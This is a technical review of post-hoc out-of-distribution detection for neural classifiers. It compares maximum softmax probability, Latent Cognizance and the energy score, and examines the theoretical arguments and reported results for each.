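Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP detected outside inputs much better than guessing on most of their tests, so the softmax outputs for these inputs are not entirely arbitrary. The table gives some of their results, with the mean MSP of the outside inputs in the third column.

| Training data | New inputs | Mean MSP of new inputs | AUROC |
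|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Words in newspaper text | Words in weblogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

An output of 0.91 makes no sense as the probability that a random noise image shows a particular digit, but it can still help detect the noise. Most real digits get outputs even closer to one, so a threshold set from the scores of valid inputs can reject much of the noise. AUROC measures this separation using only the ranking of the scores, so it can be high even though neither group's outputs are reliable as probabilities.

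The weblog test was the weakest, and it did not test inputs that belong to no class. The network labelled words by part of speech, so a noun in a weblog still belonged to one of the training classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe these examples as unusually close to the training data.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing that a classifier can help detect such inputs without a separate model of input density. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) reported AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 for softmax-based scores across datasets and networks, and noted that methods designed to do better typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

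### Why unfamiliar images often get lower outputs

Pearce and colleagues set out to explain why MSP works as well as it does. The last hidden layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers z, called its features. If we ignore the constant terms, which they found to be small in trained networks, the logit of class k is

a_k = |w_k| |z| cos θ_k

where w_k is the list of weights for class k and θ_k is the angle between w_k and z. The length of z acts as an inverse temperature. Halving it halves all the logits, which brings the outputs closer together.

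The angles between the weight vectors also matter. Pearce and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible, with the features of each class clustered tightly along its own vector. Weights in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet roughly followed this pattern. With three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. If they have length one, the largest softmax output depends on z as follows.

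| Length of z | z points along one class's vector | z points midway between two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9998 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An input from outside the training classes gets a lower output if its features are weak or appear in an unusual combination. Pearce and colleagues argue that both are common in deep networks, because training turns the layers into a filter for the features that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image usually lacks these features or has them in combinations that match no single class.

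One experiment tested the role of the angles by training networks on three kinds of handwritten digit and using pictures of clothing as outside inputs. The AUROC was 0.986 when the network learned its final weight vectors freely and 0.989 when the vectors were fixed in the evenly spread arrangement. Three uneven arrangements gave only 0.70 to 0.74. Every network classified at least 99% of the digits correctly, so test accuracy was almost no help in predicting how badly MSP would work.

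To test the filtering effect, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels and ran about 100 million random patterns through it. The patterns with the highest outputs for each digit were noisy but had features resembling that digit. This is good evidence about typical random inputs, but it cannot rule out exceptions, because the sample covered only about one in 18 quadrillion of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns.

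Pearce and colleagues think that plots of two-dimensional inputs, like the three clouds in *GIM*, are misleading about deep networks. Two input numbers contain hardly any features to extract, and the obvious way to create an outlier is to magnify a training example, which makes z longer. An unfamiliar photograph with ordinary pixel values tends to make z shorter. The ReLU theorem and the success of MSP are compatible because they concern different kinds of input.

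Other work supports the part of this account about short features. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy mapped images of house numbers closer to the origin of its feature space than CIFAR-10 test images. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves that when the features of each class have shrunk to a single point, the network's average output over an outside class is uniform. It defines outside classes by the geometry of their features, so an unseen class with features like those of a seen class doesn't count as one. A uniform average also doesn't require a uniform output for each input. If half the inputs from a class get outputs of 1 and 0 and the other half get 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and 0.5.

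In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. They found that the more unusual the test set, the closer the outputs tended to be to the class frequencies in the training data, which are 1/K each for K equally common classes. They measured how unusual each test set was by training a small model to tell it from the training data. The network's features were smaller for more unusual inputs, so the constants it adds at each layer dominated its output, and these constants alone gave roughly the class frequencies.

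Most of their test sets contained unusual examples of the training classes, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of ImageNet objects, so this is only indirect evidence about inputs that belong to no class. The trend also did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. Their theoretical analysis considers only inputs of length one or less, so it does not conflict with what Hein and colleagues proved about inputs of unlimited length.

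### Which outside inputs get high outputs?

Trained networks tend to give high outputs to inputs that belong to no class if the inputs share features with a training class, if someone has searched for inputs that get high outputs, or if the inputs' numerical values lie far beyond the training range and the network lacks suitable normalisation. Images unrelated to the training classes usually get lower outputs than valid images, but these outputs are often still not low. Hein and colleagues measured this for ordinary networks on several kinds of image.

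| Training data | Test inputs | Mean MSP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits (valid) | 0.991 | |
| | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.883 |
| | Clothing | 0.654 | 0.972 |
| | Greyscale photographs | 0.492 | 0.996 |
| | Smoothed noise | 0.463 | 0.998 |
| | Noise altered to raise the output | 1.000 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs (valid) | 0.949 | |
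| | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.856 |
| | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.872 |
| | Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| | Noise altered to raise the output | 1.000 | 0.035 |

Of the unaltered inputs, letters got the highest outputs from the digit classifier, as we would expect from their similar strokes. But how similar inputs look to people doesn't reliably predict the outputs they get. The photograph classifier gave higher outputs to smoothed noise than to photographs of other objects. The digit classifier gave this noise a mean output of only 0.46, compared with the 0.91 that Hendrycks and Gimpel found with different noise and a different network. The altered noise had an AUROC near zero, so it got higher outputs than almost all valid images. Even without alteration, 78% of the house numbers would have passed a threshold that accepted 95% of the valid photographs.

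Pearce and colleagues tried to separate the causes of such failures. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as outside inputs. A score based on the entropy of the softmax outputs had a mean AUROC of 0.884, while one based on the estimated density of the features had 0.926. They attribute the difference of 0.042 to softmax, which gives high outputs for some features unlike any from the training data, and low outputs for valid inputs that resemble two classes. They attribute the remaining 0.074 needed to reach a perfect score of 1 to feature overlap, where an outside input and a valid one have nearly the same features. The 0.074 may be too high, because it includes any errors in their density estimate.

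Feature overlap is the harder problem for a post-hoc score. Two inputs with the same features have the same logits, so no score computed from the logits can tell them apart. Better features can reduce the overlap. When Pearce and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to five new datasets, the mean AUROC rose to 0.990 for MSP and almost 1 for the density score. However, this test was easier because the five datasets (satellite images, cancer, pets, flowers and beans) have little in common.

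## How have logits been reinterpreted as a sign of validity?

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so a score computed from its outputs cannot separate logits of 2, 1 and 0 from logits of 12, 11 and 10, but a score computed from the logits themselves can. Two such scores, Latent Cognizance and the energy score, treat large logits as a sign that the input belongs to a class seen in training. Both come with an argument from probability theory.

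### Latent Cognizance

*Automatic Hand Sign Recognition* (Nakjai and Katanyukul, 2021), first presented in 2018, proposed Latent Cognizance for a program that reads Thai finger spelling from images of hands. A hand moving from one letter to the next passes through shapes that are not signs, and a softmax classifier assigns each one to some sign. In earlier work, the same researchers had divided the largest logit by the second largest and treated a low ratio as a warning. The ratio flagged likely mistakes but barely distinguished misread signs from shapes that were not signs. It also fails if the second-largest logit is zero or negative.

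Their new argument starts from the reading of softmax outputs as conditional probabilities, y_k(x) = p(y=k|x, s). By Bayes' theorem, the conditional probability of a class is its overall probability divided by the total for all the seen classes. A softmax output is also one term divided by a total, so setting the two equal gives

exp(a_k(x)) / [exp(a_1(x)) + … + exp(a_K(x))] = p(y=k, s|x) / [p(y=1, s|x) + … + p(y=K, s|x)]

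The denominator on the right is the validity p(s|x), the quantity a detector needs. Nakjai and Katanyukul noticed that exp(a_k(x)) is in the same position on the left as p(y=k, s|x) is on the right. They therefore assumed that some function turns each logit into the overall probability of its class. The equation doesn't imply this, because it fixes only the ratios between the classes.

They thought it too difficult to find that function exactly, so they looked for a simpler "cognizance function" g whose values are only proportional to the probabilities:

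g(a_k(x)) ∝ p(y=k, s|x)

Adding these up over the classes gives

g(a_1(x)) + … + g(a_K(x)) ∝ p(s|x)

If the constant of proportionality is the same for every input, the sum ranks inputs by validity. We don't need to know the constant, because it only changes where the threshold should go. We apply g to each logit, add the results and reject the input if the sum falls below the threshold. An accepted input gets the class with the largest logit, as usual.

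### Choosing the function g

The derivation does not determine g. Nakjai and Katanyukul tried the exponential because it matches the two sides of the equation term by term. They also tried the logit itself, its square, its cube and its absolute value to see what worked.

*Recognition Awareness* (Katanyukul and Nakjai, 2021) added the requirement that g be monotonic. The square and the absolute value are not monotonic, because they give the same value for logits of −5 and 5. The cube is monotonic, but it is negative for negative logits, and a probability cannot be negative. The paper mentions this as a possible problem in practice, though it did not arise in the experiment. The exponential is always positive, but a large logit can make it too big for a computer to store.

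Summing the exponentials of the logits can rank inputs differently from summing their cubes. Suppose one input has the logits 10, 0 and 0, and another has 9, 9 and 0. The exponentials add up to about 22,000 for the first input and 16,200 for the second, so the first looks more valid. The cubes add up to 1,000 and 1,458, which reverses the order. This happens because the largest logit dominates a sum of exponentials more than it dominates a sum of cubes.

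### The hand-sign test

The finger-spelling alphabet has 25 hand postures. Nakjai and Katanyukul photographed 12 people making each posture five times and expanded the 1,500 photographs to 15,000 by altering copies. They trained a convolutional network on images of nine people and tested it on images of the other three, repeating this with ten different splits. Their outside inputs were 1,122 images of hand shapes that matched none of the 25 postures. The network recognised valid signs with a mean average precision of 97.59%.

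| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sum of cubed logits | 0.929 |
| Largest logit | 0.921 |
| Sum of exponentiated logits | 0.920 |
| MSP | 0.879 |
| Largest logit minus second largest | 0.847 |
| Sum of squared logits | 0.845 |
| Largest logit divided by second largest | 0.740 |
| Sum of absolute logits | 0.726 |
| Sum of logits | 0.419 |

The exponential and cubic versions of Latent Cognizance both beat maximum softmax probability (MSP), which supports the idea that softmax discards useful information. But the largest logit alone did about as well, and using it requires no theory about overall probabilities. The results therefore favour logits over softmax outputs but give little support to the derivation behind Latent Cognizance.

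The plain sum of the logits did worse than guessing, even though Nakjai and Katanyukul adjusted for its tendency to be higher for non-signs. Training does little to make this sum track validity. Bridle's derivative implies that the loss pushes the correct class's logit up by exactly as much as it pushes the others down in total, so the pushes cancel in the sum.

The cubic function's narrow lead is weak evidence that it is the best score, because all the non-signs came from one person and Nakjai and Katanyukul compared the candidates on the same images they used to report the results. They also say that only a few of the scores could reliably distinguish non-signs in early experiments, which used a smaller network, less data and lower-resolution images. The success of a score computed from logits evidently depends on the classifier that produced them.

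### The ImageNet test

Katanyukul and Nakjai then tried the method on a much harder problem. They took AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, and tested it on three kinds of image:

- 50,000 valid photographs from the ImageNet validation set
- up to 108,000 outside photographs from 360 classes that appear in an earlier edition of ImageNet but not in the one used for training
- 15,000 fooling images, made by altering random noise until one softmax output exceeded 0.9

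They varied the number of outside photographs, so valid images made up from 28.8% to 62.5% of the test. For comparison, they used OpenMax, an older method that checks an image's logits against the typical logits for each class.

Their measure, Q1, covers both classification and rejection. It averages the mean F-score over the thousand seen classes with the F-score for rejecting outside and fooling images. The F-score combines precision (the share of images assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's images that are assigned to it) into one number between 0 and 1.

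| Share of valid images | Exponential | Cubic | OpenMax | AlexNet, rejecting nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0.578 | 0.566 | 0.553 | 0.253 |
| 50.0% | 0.575 | 0.535 | 0.579 | 0.231 |
| 33.3% | 0.591 | 0.539 | 0.602 | 0.197 |
| 28.8% | 0.595 | 0.542 | 0.606 | 0.186 |

Exponential Latent Cognizance roughly matched OpenMax in a tiny fraction of the computing time. OpenMax needed more than 11 hours to fit its statistics to the training images, and then about a second per test image. Latent Cognizance needed no fitting and took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per image, compared with 0.075 seconds for AlexNet's own classification. The cubic version did worse than the exponential one throughout, although it had done better on hand signs.

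However, OpenMax was not a strong baseline to match. Katanyukul and Nakjai also report how many images of each kind exponential Latent Cognizance accepted at the thresholds with the highest Q1. Their counts, converted to percentages, are as follows.

| Share of valid images | Valid images accepted | Outside photographs accepted | Fooling images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 72.2% | 56.3% | 4.3% |
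| 50.0% | 57.0% | 35.0% | 0.03% |
| 33.3% | 47.9% | 23.8% | 0% |
| 28.8% | 44.5% | 20.5% | 0% |

In the last setting, the method rejected all the fooling images and 85,868 of the 108,000 outside photographs, but also 27,749 of the 50,000 valid ones. Its decisions to accept or reject were right for 71.2% of the images, compared with 70.9% for OpenMax and 71.1% for rejecting every image. Accuracy is a crude measure here because the thresholds were chosen to maximise Q1, but the acceptance rates also suggest weak separation. If we treat the four rows as points on one curve, the AUROC for outside photographs is only about 0.65. Choosing a threshold by its Q1 also requires labelled outside images, which a user may not have.

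The fooling images gave a much better result. Each had a softmax output above 0.9, so a threshold on MSP would have had trouble rejecting them, yet the sums of their exponentiated logits were low. Katanyukul and Nakjai caution that the random noise may have made these images too easy to spot. They had also altered the images to raise a softmax output, not the score, so the result is weak evidence of how the score would handle images designed to raise it.

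### Misclassified and adversarial images

Many of the valid images that the method rejected were images AlexNet would have misclassified. AlexNet's reported accuracy on ImageNet is 57.1%, which would mean about 28,550 of the 50,000 valid images were classified correctly. In the last setting, exponential Latent Cognizance accepted 17,320 of these, or about 61%, but only about 23% of the misclassified images. It accepted 20.5% of outside photographs, so the score hardly separated them from valid images that AlexNet misclassified.

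Katanyukul and Nakjai repeated the test without the misclassified images. In the last setting, Q1 rose from 0.595 to 0.714 for exponential Latent Cognizance and from 0.606 to 0.726 for OpenMax. Some of this gain doesn't come from detecting outside images, because Q1 also rises with correct classification. AlexNet's Q1 rose from 0.186 to 0.267 even with no rejection. In actual use, nobody can remove the misclassified images without already knowing their correct classes.

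They suggest that the method may be better suited to predicting whether the classifier's answer is wrong, for whatever reason. That would be useful, but it is a different task from estimating validity, since a misclassified image can still be valid.

They also tested adversarial images, made by altering 15,000 real photographs until the network gave an output above 0.9 for a wrong class. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Exponential Latent Cognizance scored 0.423, the cubic version 0.458 and OpenMax 0.379, while random guessing scored 0.317. Katanyukul and Nakjai conclude that none of the three detects such images effectively. However, an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog and so belongs to a seen class, which means the low scores are not necessarily a failure to measure validity.

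### The energy score

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) derived a similar score from a different starting point, energy-based models. Such a model assigns a number called an energy to each combination of an input and a class, with lower energies for more plausible combinations. The Gibbs distribution, a formula from statistical physics, converts these energies into probabilities. For input x, it makes the probability of class k proportional to exp(−E(x, k)/T), where T is a positive number called the temperature.

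If we set the energy E(x, k) to −a_k(x) and the temperature to one, the Gibbs distribution is exactly softmax. Any softmax classifier can therefore count as an energy-based model without any change to the network. Physics also provides a way to combine the energies of all the classes into a single energy for the input, the free energy:

E(x) = −T log[exp(a_1(x)/T) + … + exp(a_K(x)/T)]

Liu and colleagues use the negative of this energy as their score, so a higher score means a more valid input. At temperature one, the score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, also called the log-sum-exp score. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give a score of log 11.11 = 2.41, and the logits 12, 11 and 10 give 12.41.

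Their case for the score is that it reflects the probability density of the input, meaning how common such inputs are. In the paper as published at the NeurIPS conference, Liu and colleagues turned the energies into a density by dividing by a constant Z, which makes the total probability of all possible inputs equal to one:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z, so log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z

The normalizing constant Z is practically impossible to compute for images, but it is the same for every input, so leaving it out does not change how the inputs rank. The joint energy-based model, an earlier network trained to fit the inputs as well as their labels, used the same density. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the energy score worked so much better than that model's log density when the two formulas differed only by a constant.

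In a revised version of the paper, Liu and colleagues dropped this equation and argued from the training loss instead. At temperature one, the cross-entropy loss for an example of class y is

E(x, y) + log[exp(−E(x, 1)) + … + exp(−E(x, K))]

Training therefore lowers the energy of the correct class and raises those of the other classes. When the network classifies an input confidently, the correct class dominates the free energy, so they expect training to lower the free energy of the training inputs overall. They still describe energy as aligned with input density, though neither argument proves that a trained classifier's energies follow that density.

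### Two arguments for the same ranking

The energy score at temperature one is the logarithm of the exponential Latent Cognizance score:

−E(x) = log[exp(a_1(x)) + … + exp(a_K(x))]

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the sum of exponentials and the negative energy rank all inputs identically. A threshold of τ on the sum accepts the same inputs as a threshold of log τ on the negative energy, so the two scores have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any test of the same network. At another temperature T, the energy score ranks inputs as Latent Cognizance would with g(a) = exp(a/T).

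Neither group's paper cites the other's. Katanyukul and Nakjai did write down the log-sum-exp formula, but as a way to keep large exponentials from overflowing:

log-sum-exp = a_max + log[exp(a_1 − a_max) + … + exp(a_K − a_max)]

Here a_max is the largest logit, so no exponent on the right is above zero. They also used this formula to explain why the largest logit had worked about as well as the exponential score on hand signs. The second term is small when one logit is well above the others, and it never exceeds log K, which is 3.2 for 25 signs.

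The two interpretations rank inputs the same way but differ in meaning. Liu and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph with a negative energy of 11.19 and a house number with one of 7.11. The corresponding sums of exponentials are about 72,400 and 1,220, a ratio of 59. Under the Latent Cognizance assumption, the photograph is 59 times as likely as the house number to belong to a seen class. Under the density equation, inputs like the photograph are 59 times as common as inputs like the house number. These differ because the probability of belonging to a seen class also depends on how common outside inputs are at each point.

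### How the score differs from MSP

Taking the logarithm of the MSP gives

log MSP = a_max − log-sum-exp

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the log of the MSP is 2 − 2.41 = −0.41. For 12, 11 and 10, it is 12 − 12.41, which is also −0.41. Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction removes the useful part of the signal. Valid inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a higher log-sum-exp, and these two differences largely cancel in the MSP. The photograph and the house number had almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, despite the large gap between their energies.

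The identity also shows that ambiguity can lower the MSP while raising the log-sum-exp score. Changing the logits from 5, 0 and 0 to 5, 5 and 5 lowers the MSP from 0.99 to 0.33, the lowest possible value with three classes, but raises the log-sum-exp score from 5.01 to 6.10. This fits the idea of adding up overall probabilities, since a valid input can be ambiguous between seen classes.

### Results for the energy score

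Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using six sets of images from outside the training classes. The figure for MSP comes first in each pair.

| Outside images | FPR95, MSP / energy | AUROC, MSP / energy |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (iSUN) | 56.0% / 33.7% | 0.898 / 0.926 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 59.5% / 40.1% | 0.882 / 0.899 |
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 30.8% / 8.3% | 0.957 / 0.984 |
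| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 52.2% / 27.6% | 0.914 / 0.942 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.5% / 35.6% | 0.919 / 0.910 |
| Textures | 59.3% / 52.8% | 0.885 / 0.852 |
| Average | 51.0% / 33.0% | 0.909 / 0.919 |

Compared with MSP, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. It raised the average AUROC by only 0.01, and lowered it for textures and house numbers. The energy score accepted fewer of these images at the FPR95 threshold, but it must have done worse than MSP at some other thresholds, so its advantage depends partly on which threshold matters to the user. Four of the six sets also consist of scenes, which gives the images where the energy score did best more weight in the average.

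The improvement was smaller in a harder test, which used a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.796, and the average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, which means nearly three quarters of the outside images still passed.

The energy score has also worked on text. In *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tested whether it could detect requests to a dialogue system that fit none of its classifier's 150 types. The F-score for these requests was 69.64% with the energy score and 44.86% with MSP. The F-score depends on the chosen threshold, so unlike AUROC, it doesn't measure ranking quality alone.

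Liu and colleagues got far better results when they continued training the network with a large collection of unrelated images. They added a penalty for valid images with high energy and unrelated images with low energy. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 dropped from 33.01% to 3.32%, with no loss of classification accuracy. Because this method requires further training, its score is no longer post-hoc.

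For the unmodified network, they recommend leaving the temperature at one, because raising it as far as 1,000 made detection worse. The formula may explain this, since a rising temperature makes the energy score rank inputs more and more by the plain sum of their logits, which did worse than guessing on hand signs. As the temperature falls towards zero, the score approaches the largest logit, which had done about as well as the exponential version.

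## Does the step from logits to validity hold?

Latent Cognizance treats the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is the denominator of softmax, as proportional to validity, while the energy score treats it as proportional to the density of the input. Neither interpretation follows from how classifiers learn, because the training loss determines the differences between the logits but not their overall level, and the training data contain no information about inputs outside the training classes. The scores still do better than chance on most tests, and the best explanation so far involves the features that networks learn.

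### What equal ratios imply

Nakjai and Katanyukul began by setting each softmax output equal to a conditional probability. The simulation by Nakjai and colleagues supports this premise near the training data, but there is little evidence for it elsewhere. Suppose it holds anyway. The exponentiated logits then have the same ratios to one another as the overall class probabilities, so one set is a multiple of the other:

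exp(a_k(x)) = c(x) × p(y=k, s|x)

The factor c(x) is the same for every class but may differ from one input to another. Adding up over the classes gives

exp(a_1(x)) + … + exp(a_K(x)) = c(x) × p(s|x)

The score is therefore the validity multiplied by an unknown factor, c(x). The argument in Latent Cognizance works only if this factor is the same for every input, but the equation does not require that. For example, the exponentials of the logits 9, 1 and 0 add up to about 8,107. That sum is consistent with a validity of 0.9 if c(x) is about 9,000, or 0.01 if c(x) is about 811,000.

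The logits 4, −4 and −5 are each 5 lower than the logits 9, 1 and 0, so both sets give the same softmax outputs (0.9995, 0.0003 and 0.0001). But the log-sum-exp scores are about 4 for the lower set and 9 for the higher one. If c(x) were constant, an input with the higher set would be 148 times as likely to be valid as one with the lower set. Yet replacing one set with the other on any training example would not change the loss, whichever class is correct.

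A constant factor would also implausibly require two clear photographs of seen classes, both almost certainly valid, to have almost the same score. If one scored 3 points below the other, its validity could be at most 0.05. In a ReLU network, the sum of the exponentials can grow without limit as the input moves away from the origin, but validity cannot exceed one, so no single constant could work for all inputs. The density reading has a similar problem, because the normalising constant Z for such a network would be infinite unless the inputs had a limited range, as pixel values do.

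Even if c(x) varied, the score could still rank inputs well. For example, if c(x) rose with validity, the score would rank inputs exactly as validity does. But the derivation gives no reason to expect this, so only experiments can show how c(x) behaves in a given network.

The cubic version of Latent Cognizance does not fit the ratio equation even for a single input. If the cubed logits were proportional to the class probabilities, logits of 2 and 1 would make the first class 8 times as likely as the second, but under softmax it is 2.72 times as likely. Katanyukul and Nakjai require the function g to be monotonic, which preserves the order of the classes but not the ratios of their probabilities. Preserving the ratios requires g(a)/g(b) = exp(a − b) for all logits a and b. Setting b to zero gives g(a) = g(0) exp(a), so g must be a multiple of the exponential. The cubic version's narrow lead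 on hand signs is therefore no evidence for the derivation.

### The part of the score that training leaves free

We can split the log-sum-exp score into a part that the loss depends on and a part that it does not. The earlier identity for the logarithm of the MSP holds for every softmax output:

log y_k = a_k − log-sum-exp

Averaging both sides over the K classes and rearranging gives

log-sum-exp = (mean of the logits) − (mean of the log y_k)

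The second term depends only on the softmax outputs. Its minimum is log K, reached when all the outputs are equal, and it grows as some outputs approach zero. The first term is the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes this level but not the outputs, a property called shift invariance.

| Logits | Mean logit | Minus the mean log output | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
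| 9, 1, 0 | 3.33 | 5.67 | 9.00 |
| 4, −4, −5 | −1.67 | 5.67 | 4.00 |

The loss is the same at every level, but a trained network still has some level. That level comes from the last layer, which computes a_k = w_k · z + b_k from the features z, the class weights w_k and a constant b_k. For the earlier cat photograph, with outputs 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the three logits are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. They add up to zero, as they do for every example. The derivative with respect to w_k is the derivative for logit k multiplied by z, so these also add up to zero over the classes. A step of plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the class weight vectors unchanged.

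Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this from shift invariance and add the effect of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The sum would otherwise keep its random initial value, but weight decay shrinks it exponentially towards zero, whatever the training data. For instance, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the sum falls to about 14% of its initial value after 40,000 steps. Kunin and colleagues measured these sums in the last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, as it trained on Tiny ImageNet, and the sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

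The mean logit of an input is the average class weight vector multiplied by the features, plus the average constant. It can change during training because the features change, but under plain gradient descent the average weight vector depends only on initialisation and weight decay. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) reports that in networks started with small weights and trained with weight decay throughout, the weights attached to each feature added up to almost exactly zero over the classes. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the derivative for each weight separately, which can stop the updates from cancelling across classes.

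If the mean logit is zero for every input, the first term vanishes, and the score becomes a function of the softmax outputs. The sum of the exponentials is then one divided by the geometric mean of the outputs. Such a network could not produce 2, 1 and 0 for one input or 12, 11 and 10 for another, since neither set has a mean of zero. It would produce 1, 0 and −1 for both. The energy score could still beat MSP in such a network, but only by making better use of the softmax outputs, especially the small ones, because softmax would have discarded no information about validity.

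### Does training lower the energy of valid inputs?

Liu and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy loss lowers the energy of the training inputs overall, which means that it raises their log-sum-exp score. We can check this by treating the logits of one example as free to move and taking a small gradient step of size η. If class j is correct, its logit rises by η(1 − y_j), and the logit of every other class k falls by ηy_k. Since the derivative of log-sum-exp with respect to a_k is y_k, the score changes by approximately

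η × [y_j − (y_1² + … + y_K²)]

For the outputs 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the squares add up to 0.510. If the photograph shows a cat, the bracket is 0.665 − 0.510 = 0.155, so the score rises. The bracket is −0.265 for a dog and −0.420 for a horse, so the score falls in both cases.

To this approximation, the score never falls when the correct class has the largest output, because the sum of the squares is a weighted average of the outputs and so cannot exceed the largest one. The bracket is zero when all the outputs are equal, as they nearly are at the start of training, and it approaches zero as the correct output approaches one. It also averages to zero over the labels when the outputs match the true class frequencies. The claim by Liu and colleagues is therefore plausible for the many training images that a network already classifies correctly, but it fails for images that the network gets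 wrong.

Even where the claim holds, it does not imply that valid inputs get higher scores than outside ones. All inputs pass through the same weights, so a step that raises a training input's score can also raise an outside input's score, and the loss contains no term that would lower the outside input's score. Suppose a valid input has the logits 2, 1 and 0, and an outside input has 1, 0.5 and 0. Doubling all the weights and constants in the last layer doubles the logits. If the first class is correct for the valid input, its loss drops from 0.41 to 0.14 and its score rises from 2.41 to 4.14. The outside input's score also rises, from 1.68 to 2.41. The gap grows here, but only because the outside input started with smaller logits.

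### Training the free level as a density

A network can learn the overall level of its logits if the loss includes a term that depends on it. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, did this with their joint energy-based model. They define the joint density of an input and its class as

p(x, y=k) = exp(a_k(x)) / Z

Summing the joint density over the classes gives p(x), the density that Liu and colleagues later used. Dividing the joint density by p(x) gives softmax again. The overall level of the logits affects the density but not the class probabilities, and Grathwohl and colleagues call this level an "extra degree of freedom".

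The joint training objective, log p(x, y), is the sum of log p(y|x) and log p(x). The usual cross-entropy loss trains the first term. Training the second requires raising the log-sum-exp score at real images and lowering it at images generated from the model's own density. Generation starts from random noise or a stored image generated earlier and takes 20 steps, each of which changes the pixels in a direction that raises the score and adds a little noise. If the model gives high scores to images unlike the training data, the generated images drift towards them and training lowers their scores, a step that ordinary classifier training lacks.

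The resulting network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If the log-sum-exp score detects outside inputs because it approximates a density, training it to be a density should improve detection. The table compares AUROCs for the trained density, MSP from the same network, and MSP from an ordinary classifier.

| Images from outside CIFAR-10 | Trained density | MSP, same network | MSP, ordinary classifier |
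|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Interpolations of CIFAR-10 images | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The trained density beat the ordinary classifier's MSP only on faces and never beat the MSP of its own network. On house numbers, its AUROC of 0.67 was far below the 0.910 that Liu and colleagues reported for the log-sum-exp score of a network without density training, although the two networks differ in other ways.

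One possible reason is that the model learned the density poorly. Grathwohl and colleagues report that training was unstable and regularly diverged, so they had to restart it with different settings. But a more accurate density might not help. They also tested Glow, a generative model whose densities can be computed exactly, and its density had an AUROC of 0.05 on house numbers. Glow assigned nearly all of them a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. These results undermine the idea that the energy score works because it measures density, but they don't explain why it works.

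### Familiar features as an alternative explanation

Dietterich and Guyer propose that scores based on logits succeed because outside inputs lack familiar features. Pearce and colleagues explained the success of MSP in a similar way. An image of an unknown object tends to contain fewer of the patterns the network learned to recognise, such as a wheel or a beak, so fewer features respond and the largest logit is lower, even if the network detects nothing new in the image. Dietterich and Guyer's hypothesis concerns the largest logit, but it also applies to the log-sum-exp score, which exceeds the largest logit by at most log K.

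This account needs no assumption about c(x). It works even if the mean logit is always zero, as in the earlier arrangement of three class weight vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart. The table shows how both scores depend on the features for this arrangement.

| Length of the features | MSP, along one class's vector | Log-sum-exp, along one class's vector | MSP, midway between two | Log-sum-exp, midway between two |
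|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9998 | 6.00 | 0.50 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 2.10 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

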